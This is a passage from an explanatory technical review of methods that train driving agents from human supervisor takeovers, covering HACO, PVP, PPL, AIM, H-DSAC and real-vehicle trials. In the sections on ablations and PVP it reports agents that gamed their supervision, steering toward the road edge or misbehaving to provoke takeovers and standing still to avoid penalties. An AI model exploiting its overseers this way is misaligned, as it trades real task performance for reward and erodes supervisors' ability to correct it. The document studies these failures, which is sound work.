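I(s, a) is 1 if the supervisor would reject action a in state s and 0 otherwise. G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes an action the supervisor would reject in state s. For example, suppose that at a junction the agent proposes waiting with probability 0.7 and pulling out with probability 0.3, and the supervisor always rejects pulling out and makes the car wait instead. G is then 0.3, and the car waits with probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. The recorded driving therefore contains no errors, although the agent alone would pull out three times in ten.

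The agent learns a proxy value Q(s, a), which estimates how well an action fits what the supervisor wants. On every takeover step, training reduces Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h), which lowers the value of the rejected action a_n and raises the value of the human action a_h. The two values only need to rank the human action above the rejected one.

A second part of the training spreads these values to steps without a takeover. It moves the value of the action the car carried out towards

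γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π_n(a′|s′)],

averaged over the actions a′ that the agent might choose in the next state s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this target would also include a reward. Without one, an action gets a high value mainly by leading to states where the agent can do what the supervisor prefers.

The term −α log π_n is larger for less likely actions. Its average is α times the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are. This bonus keeps the agent trying different actions wherever the supervisor permits them, so it visits more of the situations the supervisor accepts. The values learned from takeovers then have more chances to spread.

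These two parts are not enough, because the values describe a car with a supervisor on board. An agent could score well by driving badly and relying on the supervisor to correct it. HACO therefore adds a penalty for causing a takeover. In these experiments, an action is a pair of numbers, steering and acceleration, each between −1 and 1, so it can be drawn as an arrow. The penalty is 1 − cos(a_n, a_h), which depends on the angle between the agent's action a_n and the human's action a_h.

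Suppose the agent proposes (0, 1), full acceleration straight ahead, and the supervisor chooses (−0.6, −0.8), steering to one side while braking hard. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × (−0.8) = −0.8 and the cost is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If the agent instead proposes (−0.6, 0.8) and the supervisor chooses (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The cost is then only 0.04, because the agent's proposal was already close to the supervisor's choice.

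The cosine does not depend on how strong an action is. An agent that brakes at (0, −0.1) when the supervisor brakes at (0, −1) therefore incurs no cost, although the weaker braking might not save a pedestrian. This cost doesn't help the agent learn the difference, but the proxy value can, because it still ranks the supervisor's braking higher.

HACO assigns the cost only to the first step of a takeover, and a second value estimate, Q_int, adds up the expected future costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1.8 that comes ten steps later counts as about 1.63 now, so the agent also learns to avoid the actions that led to the takeover. The policy is then trained to maximise Q − α log π_n − Q_int. These three terms favour actions the supervisor prefers, keep the agent's choices varied and discourage actions likely to lead to a takeover.

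### HACO's results in 2022

Li and colleagues trained the agent on 50 MetaDrive scenes with traffic, cones and other obstacles, then tested it without human help on 50 others. During training, a person watched with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. Training took 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The best of the other methods tested was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained with a penalty for collisions.

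| Driver | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Test success | Violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| SAC with collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Human | – | – | 0.98 | 0.16 |

HACO had about 92 times fewer violations in training than SAC, mostly because it trained for far fewer steps. It had about 1.0 violation per 1,000 steps, compared with 2.8 for SAC, so supervision cut the average rate by a factor of less than three. The shorter training is still a benefit, because each step on a road exposes people to risk. But HACO still had 30 violations in 50 minutes with a person watching throughout, which would be far too many in a real car.

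The human supervisor made training much safer, but the finished agent was no safer than the SAC agent. It had slightly more violations per test drive, a difference well within the measurement uncertainty, and about five times as many as the human.

The 50 test scenes were new, but they came from the same program as the training scenes, so they were only mildly unfamiliar. Li and colleagues also trained an agent with HACO in CARLA's Town 1 and tested it in Town 2, where it succeeded in only 35 per cent of drives. An agent trained with PPO had the same success rate, but it took 500,000 training steps, compared with 8,000 for HACO, and committed about seven times as many violations in the test. Takeovers again made learning faster but did not make the agent more likely to reach its destination in a new town.

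The experiments used very few human supervisors. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, with one person supervising each run. They ran the other human-supervised methods and the modified versions of HACO only once each. A difference between two such runs could come from the supervisor as easily as from the method.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected danger during supervised training. The limit depends on how often the supervisor chooses an unsafe action and how often the supervisor fails to stop one by the agent. If each happens once in 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, these errors add (0.001 + 0.001) / (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 to the limit. Another term in the limit grows as the supervisor gives the agent more freedom. The size of this term is unclear because the last line of the proof squares an error rate that is not squared in the line before. The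 limit applies only while the supervisor is present.

### Agents that exploit or avoid the supervisor

Li and colleagues also trained versions of HACO with parts removed, and two of these failed completely. One of them had no penalty for takeovers, and its agent drove straight for the edge of the road. During training, this made the supervisor take over and demonstrate good driving, which raised the proxy value. When the agent drove without a supervisor, its success rate was zero.

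An engineer can spot this failure from a takeover rate that stays high as training continues, especially if the takeovers happen on easy stretches. Because the combined driving of human and agent may look excellent throughout, the engineer has to test the agent alone, in simulation, at regular intervals.

In the other failed version, every takeover carried the same penalty, however good the agent's action had been. This agent learned to stay at its starting point. A stationary car needs few corrections, so a falling takeover rate would look like progress. The agent also had the fewest violations of any version, 0.42 per test drive, about half as many as the full method. The problem shows up only in measures such as distance covered and success rate, which was again zero.

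Li and colleagues think the fixed cost failed because people take over at slightly the wrong time. Suppose the agent drifts towards the kerb, begins to steer back, and the supervisor takes over half a second later. The agent is then penalised for steering back. If this happens often, every action near a hazard comes to carry a high cost, and the agent can avoid it only by not driving. The cosine cost largely avoids this problem because the agent and the supervisor are steering the same way.

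The cosine cost cannot identify the action that caused the trouble, though. When the mistake happened several seconds before the takeover, as when a car takes a hill crest too fast, someone has to look for it. If the agent gets worse at recoveries it used to manage, the wrong actions may be getting the blame. The engineer can then replay the seconds before each takeover and use the supervisor's stated reason to help mark where the driving first went wrong.

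Even the full version of HACO drove too cautiously. Supervisors usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the demonstrations contain a lot of slow driving. The agent therefore learned to drive slowly and to give way too often at junctions. An engineer can detect this by comparing the agent's speeds and waiting times with those of human drivers on the same roads.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a second penalty to this kind of learning, for disturbing the traffic behind. It models how following cars respond, so that the agent learns to avoid sudden braking that would spread back through the queue. The supervisor can also help by returning the car to normal speed before handing back control, and by sometimes taking over when the agent is needlessly slow. Otherwise the agent sees the supervisor brake for danger but never drive on once the danger has passed.

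How often the supervisor takes over also affects what the agent learns. HACO's test success fell from 83 to 40 per cent when the supervisor made a few long takeovers instead of many short ones, though this was a single run. Many short corrections give the agent more examples of the moment when its driving became unacceptable. On a real road, however, the supervisor has to keep control until the danger has passed, even if a shorter takeover would teach the agent more.

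### When interruptions bias a learner

Agents can also learn to avoid interruptions under an ordinary programmed reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines when this happens. In the paper's example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the task, it underestimates the reward for working outside and learns to stay indoors.

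A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should end up with the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property can depend on a small detail of how it updates its value estimates.

Suppose a car can take a route through a roundabout, worth 1, or a detour, worth 0.8. On half of its approaches to the roundabout, the supervisor takes over and parks the car, which is worth 0. The Sarsa algorithm updates its values using the action the car actually takes next, so it learns that approaching the roundabout is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the car takes the detour. Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the car takes it. It therefore still values the approach at 1, and the car chooses the roundabout.

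Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa is not, although a simple change makes it so. The proof is about the agent's long-run behavior and assumes that the agent keeps exploring enough despite the interruptions. It doesn't cover large neural networks, which may never settle on correct values.

The result also assumes that the programmed reward already describes good driving, so the agent has nothing to learn from being interrupted. HACO has no such reward and must learn from interruptions, which it penalizes. An agent that avoids a roundabout because supervisors often take over there may therefore be responding as intended. But if the supervisor took over only to test the brakes or because a shift had ended, the agent has nothing to learn about driving from the takeover. The software should let the supervisor mark such takeovers so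 that the engineer can exclude them from the penalty.

### Fixed labels for good and bad actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, present a simpler way to learn values from takeovers. Their method, PVP, gives the human action a target value of +1 and the rejected action a target value of −1. On each takeover step, training reduces

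(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

HACO's training can keep widening the gap between the value of the human's action and the value of the agent's, which can make the agent learn extreme actions. PVP prevents this by giving each value a fixed target. When Peng and colleagues replaced these targets with the kind of ranking HACO uses, success in CARLA fell from 73 to 27 per cent.

PVP spreads the values to other steps by moving Q(s, a) towards γ times the highest value in the next state. If the best action in the next state is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, the step before it is worth 0.99 and the one before that about 0.98. This update lets the agent learn from driving in which the human did not take over, which HG-DAgger does not use. Without this update, PVP's success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

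The agent can learn to provoke takeovers if it simply receives a reward of +1 for each human step and −1 for each rejected action. The usual update needs the state that follows each action, which is unknown for a rejected action because the car never carries it out. That leaves only the +1, so with γ = 0.99, an agent that makes the supervisor drive indefinitely would collect up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while an agent that drives perfectly would collect nothing. In an early experiment by Peng and colleagues, the agent learned only to behave badly so that the person would keep control.

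PVP's labels avoid that trap, but with this formula the agent learns to escape from trouble better than it learns to stay out of it. Suppose the supervisor brakes just before a collision. Training lowers the value of the agent's proposed action at that moment and raises the value of braking. The action before that leads to a state whose best action is worth 1, so its own value approaches 0.99, even if it created the danger. Supervisors should therefore take over at the original mistake when they can. For example, if they slow the car well before a blind crest, the −1 is assigned to the agent's choice to drive too fast.

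PVP takes half of each training batch from human takeovers and half from the agent's own driving, so that the agent keeps learning from rare corrections. Before this change, agents sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, even though the supervisor had shown them several times. The start lasts only a moment, so the data contained few examples of it. Without the balanced batches, the success rate in CARLA fell to 33 per cent.

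The other change was to remove random exploration from the agent's driving. Supervisors found random actions tiring because they had to correct a car that kept twitching and could suddenly veer towards the roadside. On a scale where 5 means the least stress, they gave PVP 4.7 and HACO 2.3. Consistent behaviour also matters for safety, since it can help a supervisor foresee a mistake.

In PVP's main MetaDrive test, a person supervised the agent by keyboard for 40,000 steps and drove for 14,600 of them. The agent crashed 77 times in training, while an agent trained for a million steps with TD3, the ordinary algorithm on which PVP builds, crashed about 1,740 times. After training, the PVP agent succeeded in 86 per cent of test drives and averaged 0.90 crashes per drive, while the TD3 agent succeeded in 70 per cent and averaged 0.47. As with HACO, supervision made training much safer but did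 not give the finished agent a lower crash rate.

Peng and colleagues also report the saved version that did best in the test scenes, so the 86 per cent is probably somewhat optimistic.

### Learning from where the car was heading

When a supervisor takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous states, so the agent gets no examples of what to do in them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a method, PPL, meant to fill this gap. The software predicts where the car would go if it repeated its current action for the next 10 steps, or one second, and shows the path on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.

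PPL assumes that the supervisor's correction would also be better than the agent's action in the first few predicted states. If the supervisor steers away from the kerb now, the software also records that steering away is better 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds further along the predicted path, without the car having to visit those states. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the supervisor's action than the rejected one in each predicted state. It also teaches the agent to copy what the supervisor did in the states the car did visit.

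If the agent predicts too few states, it learns little about the danger ahead, but if it predicts too many, the correction no longer fits the later ones. A gentle turn that is enough now may be far too weak half a second later. Predicting four steps worked best in MetaDrive. In tests with a program as supervisor, PPL succeeded in 81 per cent of drives, compared with 42 per cent when it only copied the corrections. It succeeded in 4 per cent when it learned only from the predicted states, so it needs the real demonstrations as well.

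With real people supervising and 10,000 training steps, PPL reached 76 per cent success, compared with 46 per cent for PVP and 11 per cent for HACO. The supervisor drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP, and PPL's training took 12 minutes. PPL clearly improves how much an agent can learn from a short session, at least in this simulator.

On a real road, a one-second preview would be too short, because even a ready supervisor needs about a second to respond. A longer preview would be less accurate. The simple version of the predictor assumes that all other road users stay still, which is fine when the hazard is a kerb but not when it is a car entering a roundabout. PPL tolerates some prediction error. In MetaDrive, it still did better than the other methods when Cai and colleagues added random noise of up to 25 per cent to the predicted states, but that test does not cover errors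 from wrong assumptions about other drivers, which are not random.

### Learning when to ask

The same three researchers also used takeovers to teach an agent when to call for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes their method, AIM, which learns a value that is high when the agent's action is likely to make a supervisor step in. The supervisor watches the first two drives. After that, the agent calls for help when this value is in the top 5 per cent of values from its recent driving. The supervisor hands back control once the agent's proposed actions are close enough to their own.

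AIM can respond to errors missed by an uncertainty alarm based on disagreement between networks. In one MetaDrive example, AIM called for help when a car ahead turned suddenly, but the agent's uncertainty stayed low. In another, the uncertainty alarm called for help on a bend that the agent could already handle. AIM's value falls in situations where the agent has learned to act as the supervisor would, so the agent stops requesting help there.

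When the expert watched 2,000 steps of practice, AIM's agent succeeded in 82 per cent of test drives, compared with 62 per cent for PVP and 58 per cent for ThriftyDAgger. But AIM's agent practised for 7,700 steps in total and PVP's for only 2,000, because a PVP supervisor has to watch every step. After about 5,000 steps of practice each, the two agents deviated from the expert about equally often in critical situations. AIM therefore mainly saves the supervisor's time. Its agent drives unwatched for about three-quarters of its practice, which is fine in a simulator but not on a road.

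A program played the expert in all these tests. It could take over instantly and judged more consistently than a person would. AIM also learns when to raise its alarm from situations in which the expert has already acted, so it too could fail to raise the alarm at the agent's first roundabout.

### Corrections for large driving models

Newer work uses takeovers to correct driving models built on large pretrained networks. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) record the state, the model's action and the human action whenever a person corrects one of three such models in CARLA. A smaller network learns from these records to predict the human action and the probability P that a takeover is needed. The car's action is P times the predicted human action plus (1 − P) times the original model's action.

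The models' driving scores, which combine progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose by 32 to 47 per cent. The human corrections came from eight CARLA towns that include motorways, junctions and roundabouts, so the gains are weak evidence about kinds of road missing from the data.

Blending two actions can also be dangerous. For example, the original model might steer at −0.5 to pass an obstacle on the left, while the learned human action is to steer at +0.5 and pass it on the right. If P is 0.5, the blended steering is 0 and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Choosing one of the two actions would avoid this. Blending is safest when both actions steer in roughly the same direction, but the correction also matters least in those cases.

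### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The four MetaDrive studies, on HACO, PVP, PPL and AIM, tested some of the same methods and got very different success rates.

| Method | Li and colleagues: person with steering wheel | Peng and colleagues: person with keyboard | Cai and colleagues (PPL): person, 10,000 steps | Cai and colleagues (AIM): program, 2,000 expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
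| HG-DAgger | 0.04 | 0.05 | – | 0.61 |
| IWR | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 | – |
| HACO | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.11 | – |
| PVP | – | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| PPL | – | – | 0.76 | – |
| AIM | – | – | – | 0.82 |

HACO's success rate fell from 83 to 14 per cent when Peng and colleagues ran it with a keyboard, even though it had 10,000 more training steps. The keyboard may be part of the reason, since it gives much coarser steering than a wheel. The supervisor could also have made a difference, and this was a single run. Engineers who adopt these methods therefore can't assume that the published success rates will hold with other supervisors and controls.

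In each of the four studies, the researchers' own method performed best. Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou worked on all four, so the results are not independent. The later methods probably do learn faster, because experiments that removed one part at a time give plausible reasons for the improvement. But before choosing a method for a car, an engineer should compare at least two, with several of the car's future supervisors overseeing the training. The engineer should then test the trained agents without supervision on types of road that none of them has practised on.

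## Learning under supervision on real vehicles

Most of the methods in the MetaDrive comparisons have been used only in simulation. A few teams have trained an agent on a real vehicle under human supervision, usually a small vehicle on a short route. Carmakers can also record takeovers in cars already on the road and train the next version of the software on the recordings.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

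Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, describe what they call the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to drive a real car. In 2007, an earlier agent had learned on board a car to follow a GPS track in an area without obstacles. Wayve's new agent had to stay in its lane using a single camera.

The car was a modified Renault Twizy, an electric two-seater weighing 500 kg, and the route was a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent started with random network weights and chose a steering angle and a target speed. Its reward was its forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The total reward was therefore roughly the distance the car covered before a takeover. Unlike HACO and PVP, the method did not use what the driver did after taking over.

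After each episode, the driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane while the on-board computer spent about 25 seconds improving the policy. After 11 episodes and 15 minutes, the car drove the whole stretch without a takeover. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers, so the agent had learned to steer. This version first compressed each camera image into a short list of numbers. A version that learned from raw pixels took 35 episodes and still needed one takeover in the test. Both results are the best for their version, not averages.

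The speed limit made it reasonable to start from nothing. At 10 km/h, a safety driver who reacts in 1 second can stop the car within about 3.3 metres. The driver could therefore wait to intervene until the car had left its lane and could not recover.

The test used the training road. Since the car had covered only 195.5 metres in training, at least 54 of the 250 metres must have been new to it, but they were more of the same lane. The agent did not have to handle junctions or choose a route to a destination.

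Two details of the set-up are worth copying. When an episode ended for a reason unrelated to the driving, such as another driver wanting to use the road, the safety driver could use an "undo" command to restore the policy to its state before the episode. This kept irrelevant takeovers out of the training. Kendall and colleagues also had to tune the random exploration to suit the safety driver, because stronger, more varied noise exposes the agent to more situations but makes the car harder for the driver to anticipate.

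Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that their reward gets less useful as the agent improves. Training episodes averaged about 18 metres, so the agent constantly received new information about its mistakes. An agent that needs a takeover once in several thousand kilometres receives almost none. According to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023), Wayve demonstrated driving in complex city traffic a year later, but with a policy that learned by copying human drivers.

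### Robots in a corridor and a car park

Small robots are a cheaper way to test whether learning from takeovers still works with noisy sensors and delayed controls. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) trains a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. It uses PVP, except that the policy also copies the supervisor's actions directly.

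The delivery robot learned to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide without hitting obstacles or people, using colour and depth images. Both robots learned to follow a person around an empty car park at a distance of about 4 metres. Neither robot had been trained beforehand. Each training run took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which meant about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

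In the corridor, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of driving straight and all 20 of stopping for a person who suddenly appeared. It passed a static obstacle in 85 per cent of trials and a moving person in 90 per cent. A policy trained to copy about 2,000 steps of human control succeeded in 25 to 60 per cent of trials on the same four tests. This policy often got stuck facing a wall, because good demonstrations rarely include that situation.

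One test used behaviour that never occurred in training. The person walked off at a right angle to the robot as soon as the trial began, and so tended to leave the camera's view. The supervised four-legged robot kept up in all 20 trials, while the copying policy failed every time. The supervised robot had sometimes lost sight of the person during training, and the supervisor had shown it how to recover. This is good evidence that corrections teach recovery on real hardware. However, the test was not in a new place, and a robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

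Failing to pass a person in 2 of 20 trials is a nuisance when a robot does it in a corridor, but a car with that failure rate would be too dangerous to allow near a pedestrian crossing.

### A campus vehicle in Tianjin

In October 2025, Li and colleagues used the approach on roads with other traffic. In *From Learning to Mastery*, they trained an unmanned ground vehicle on the Tianjin University campus with a method called H-DSAC. A driver could take control with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals.

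Separate software detected obstacles with a laser scanner and converted them into 240 distances, the format MetaDrive uses. The policy received these distances along with the vehicle's speed, its position and angle in the lane, the next 30 points on the route, and instructions such as "turn left". Because it received this information instead of camera images, it had much less to learn than Wayve's agent, which learned from pixels.

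Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or about 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues put it at about two. For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. The takeover rate then fell until about step 50,000, when it jumped because pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the task harder. It fell again by step 60,000, and from about step 80,000 the vehicle completed its training route without help.

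The jump came after more than 80 minutes of mostly improving driving, when a supervisor may have grown complacent. Anyone adding a new kind of traffic should first warn the supervisor and lower the speed.

Li and colleagues also tested the vehicle on a second route, which it had not trained on. It steered round an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a junction with heavy traffic. This is the only one of the three on-vehicle experiments that included a test on a different route. But Li and colleagues describe individual manoeuvres without giving a success rate, and both routes are on the same campus, so the second may not have included any new kinds of junction. They also plot the takeover rate without giving the number of takeovers, and they do not report the vehicle's speed.

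### A spread of values instead of one number

H-DSAC keeps PVP's targets of +1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the rejected one. It changes the proxy value from a single number to a bell curve with mean Q and standard deviation σ.

If the supervisor is inconsistent, almost the same action beside a parked car might get +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A single estimate of the action's value will settle at 0, the same as for an action whose value is always 0. H-DSAC can learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation shows that the labels conflict.

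The spread also changes how strongly each label affects the mean. For the supervisor's action, training pushes Q upwards with a strength of (1 − Q)/σ². If Q is 0.5, the push is 50 when the spread σ is 0.1 but only 2 when it is 0.5. A surprising value therefore has less influence where values have varied a lot, which is meant to prevent overestimation.

But the H-DSAC agent still chooses actions by their mean value, so a wide spread doesn't make the car slow down or call the supervisor.

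In MetaDrive, H-DSAC averaged 0.31 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.65 for PVP. Their success rates were close, at 83 and 80 per cent, and the supervisor did a similar share of the driving. But PVP and H-DSAC build on different learning algorithms, so the spread may not explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, comparing two algorithms that use no supervisor. SAC averaged 1.00 crashes per drive, and its distributional version averaged 0.47. The evidence for the spread is decent in simulation, but only H-DSAC drove the real vehicle, so nobody knows whether PVP would have done worse there.

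### Why copying a late takeover teaches lateness

Production cars generate far more takeovers than any experiment with one vehicle. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues used 11,162 recorded takeovers, about 4 million frames, from such cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In one recording, the car missed a right turn. In another, it left too little room for a sanitation worker entering its path. In a third, the driver took over on a sharply curved ramp, where the car might have hit the kerb.

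These recordings contain the car's mistakes as well as the driver's corrections, so training the model to copy them would also train it to repeat the mistakes.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a worker steps into its lane 25 metres ahead. The model does nothing. After 1.5 seconds, with 10 metres left, the driver takes over and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, just enough to stop. After the worker appears, the recorded path has 1.5 seconds at steady speed followed by hard braking, so a model that copies it learns to wait 1.5 seconds before braking hard.

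Constant replanning makes this worse. The model plans 6 seconds ahead but makes a new plan ten times a second, so the car carries out only the start of each one. Fifteen plans in a row would start at steady speed and brake only later, so the car would not slow down during that time. If it then braked half a second later than the driver had, it would have to decelerate at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than the tyres can usually provide. Braking as soon as the worker appeared would have required only 2 metres per second squared.

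Copying can also teach the opposite error, because a model that copies an unnecessary takeover may give up a reasonable manoeuvre.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues compensate for late corrections by shifting the recorded correction earlier by Δ = 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 seconds. The software removes the first Δ seconds of the recorded path and moves the rest to start at the car's present position. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the shifted path is p(s + Δ) − p(Δ). With a shift of 1.5 seconds, the car in the example brakes immediately and stops 15 metres short of the worker.

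A shifted path isn't always a good one. If the driver took over to make a right turn, starting the same turn 1.5 seconds earlier could put the car over the kerb. In two of the four recordings that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area. The researchers therefore treat shifted paths only as candidates. The other candidates are the recorded path, the model's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or shortened versions of each plan. Including the shifted paths, there are 134 candidates.

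A separate network, the scorer, then rates the candidates. It learns mainly from normal driving and from human driving after a takeover, where it is trained to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. For the 6 seconds before a takeover, training instead pushes the recorded path's score below roughly the average of the alternatives. Training doesn't label any particular alternative as good, because the car never drove them.

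The best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target only in those 6 seconds, and only if it scores at least 0.1 higher. About a third of the targets in that window changed. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the model that plan and choose paths. The scorer runs before the update, so the car needs no extra computing power.

They tested the resulting model on scenes rebuilt from other takeover recordings. In these scenes, the model's decisions determined where the car went and what input the model received next. The table shows the share of scenes in which the car passed the automated checks.

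| Situation | Deployed model | Copying the recordings | Ren and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

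The number of failures fell from 171 to 108. Copying alone helped overall but made the model slightly worse when another vehicle cut in. Late corrections would have this effect, but the difference is only about five scenes, so it may be due to chance. The improved model still failed nearly half the time when it had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic.

The size of the shift seems to matter. The success rate was 75.93 per cent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.48 per cent with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This is weak evidence that many corrections should have started about 2 seconds sooner, because there is only one result per setting and other changes to the candidates also moved the success rate by several points. Replacing targets more freely did not help. When Ren and colleagues removed the 6-second window and the 0.1 margin, the scorer replaced more than twice as many targets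 and the success rate fell by about two points.

These are the best results so far for learning from real drivers' takeovers, but they come from scenes with replayed traffic. The checks that Ren and colleagues describe detect collisions and invalid output, so they may not catch a missed turn, although navigation caused more takeovers than anything else. The updated model has no reported road test. One of the two corresponding authors has an address at the carmaker Changan.

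### Warnings a second ahead

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao and colleagues, March 2026) introduces TakeVLA, a method that uses language to address lateness. It trains a vision-language-action model, which writes a short statement about what to do and then plans a path based on that statement. All the experiments were run in the CARLA simulator, where a program took over instead of a person.

For the last second before a takeover, there is no expert steering or braking to copy, so Gao and colleagues train only the model's statement for that second, using a warning that matches the reason for the takeover. Before an emergency stop, for example, the model should write that it must stop now to avoid a collision, while the original label would have been only to slow down behind the car ahead. The more urgent statement should then make the model brake earlier.

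In the first round of training, the warnings gave the model more room, raising the average time to collision with road users ahead from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds. The success rate, or share of routes completed, rose only from 68.04 to 68.35 per cent. Over the whole process, it rose from 64.84 per cent before the first round to 73.73 per cent after the third. Most of that gain came from the takeover data and from repeating the process.

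Ren and colleagues change the path and can move a correction by up to 2.5 seconds, so their method better suits the delays of human drivers. TakeVLA's result is still useful to them because it shows how the share of takeover data affects driving. The model drove best when takeovers made up 20 per cent of the training samples and worst when they made up all of them. Training only on takeovers risks making the model worse at the ordinary driving it already does well.

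### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

*World Engine* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, some of them at Huawei, reports a road test of a retrained production model, an update to Huawei's driving system. The starting model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving in over 100 cities. The retraining method searches driving logs for scenes where the model's plan would lead to a collision or take the car off the road, rebuilds them, and varies the traffic. The model then practises in these scenes by trial and error instead of copying takeovers.

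In Huawei's own simulator, the update reduced collisions with vehicles cutting in by 45.5 per cent and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8 per cent. The team then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, with two daytime runs on a route of urban motorways and elevated roads and one night-time run on town and residential roads. The updated model needed no takeovers, while the original needed one when it tried to accelerate as a car began to merge in front, forcing the other driver to abandon the lane change.

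The difference between one takeover and none is very little evidence that the update improved the model. If the original model needed a takeover every 200 km on average, a model that was no better would still get through 200 km without one 37 per cent of the time. The simulator results, from thousands of scenes, are much stronger evidence. The road test mainly shows that the update caused no obvious new problems in ordinary traffic.

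It wasn't a test on unfamiliar roads either. The training data was too large for the researchers to check whether it included the test routes. They also accept that their method can't find or reconstruct unusual road geometry that no car has recorded. A fleet's data can therefore show problems at a new kind of roundabout only after one of its cars has driven there with a supervisor ready to intervene.

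The studies also differ in the size and speed of their cars. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has 100 times the kinetic energy of Wayve's Twizy at 10 km/h, so a mistake that was harmless on the private road could kill someone. The fleet studies involve full-sized cars in traffic, but the learning happens afterwards on computers. No full-sized car in these studies learned by trial and error at ordinary speeds among the public. The developers carried out all the evaluations themselves.

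### Learning while driving, or between drives

The experiments with Wayve's car, the robots and the campus vehicle all used online learning, in which the policy changes during the training session. Ren and colleagues and *World Engine* used offline learning, in which the policy stays fixed during driving and engineers later retrain it on recordings.

With online learning, the supervisor can correct the agent, see within minutes whether the correction worked, and correct it again. This is probably why the robots needed only 7 minutes of supervision. The danger is that nobody has tested the policy that will drive the next hundred metres. An update prompted by a parked van might change how the car behaves at a junction, and the agent may forget an old danger while it practises something else, as happened in Pong. Early takeovers also often depend on the supervisor knowing the agent's habits,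 and that knowledge goes out of date during the drive. Wayve reduced these problems by updating the policy only between episodes and keeping a way to undo the last update.

With offline learning, engineers can test a new version on held-out layouts before it drives anywhere and reject it if it has become worse, but every car keeps the old fault in the meantime. The recordings also come from the old model's driving, so they may not cover the situations that the new one gets into. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained the model directly to get high scores from the scorer. Success reached only 77.34 per cent, perhaps because the model began to propose paths unlike any in the scorer's training data.

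Any update sent to a whole fleet can also spread a mistake quickly, as the software release behind Waymo's school-bus violations did. Ren and colleagues expect carmakers to send their updates over the air.

Offline learning can be repeated. Yang and colleagues note that developers still mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training, and they suggest that continual improvement may depend on repeatedly feeding new feedback into training. The evidence on repeated rounds is mixed. TakeVLA's driving score and success rate improved in each of three rounds, but in *World Engine* repeated rounds tended to destabilise a small model with 58 million parameters. The researchers suspect that the model was too small to learn from new corrections without disrupting what it had already learned. Engineers therefore need to repeat the old tests after every round, along with any new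 ones.

When a full-sized car drives among other people, its policy should stay fixed during each drive. Before the next drive, the engineer can retrain it, test it on the held-out layouts and on the situations that led to earlier takeovers, and tell the supervisor what has changed. Online learning is easier to justify on a closed road at around 10 km/h, where a supervisor can let the agent make a mistake and still stop the car in time.

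## When supervision can be reduced

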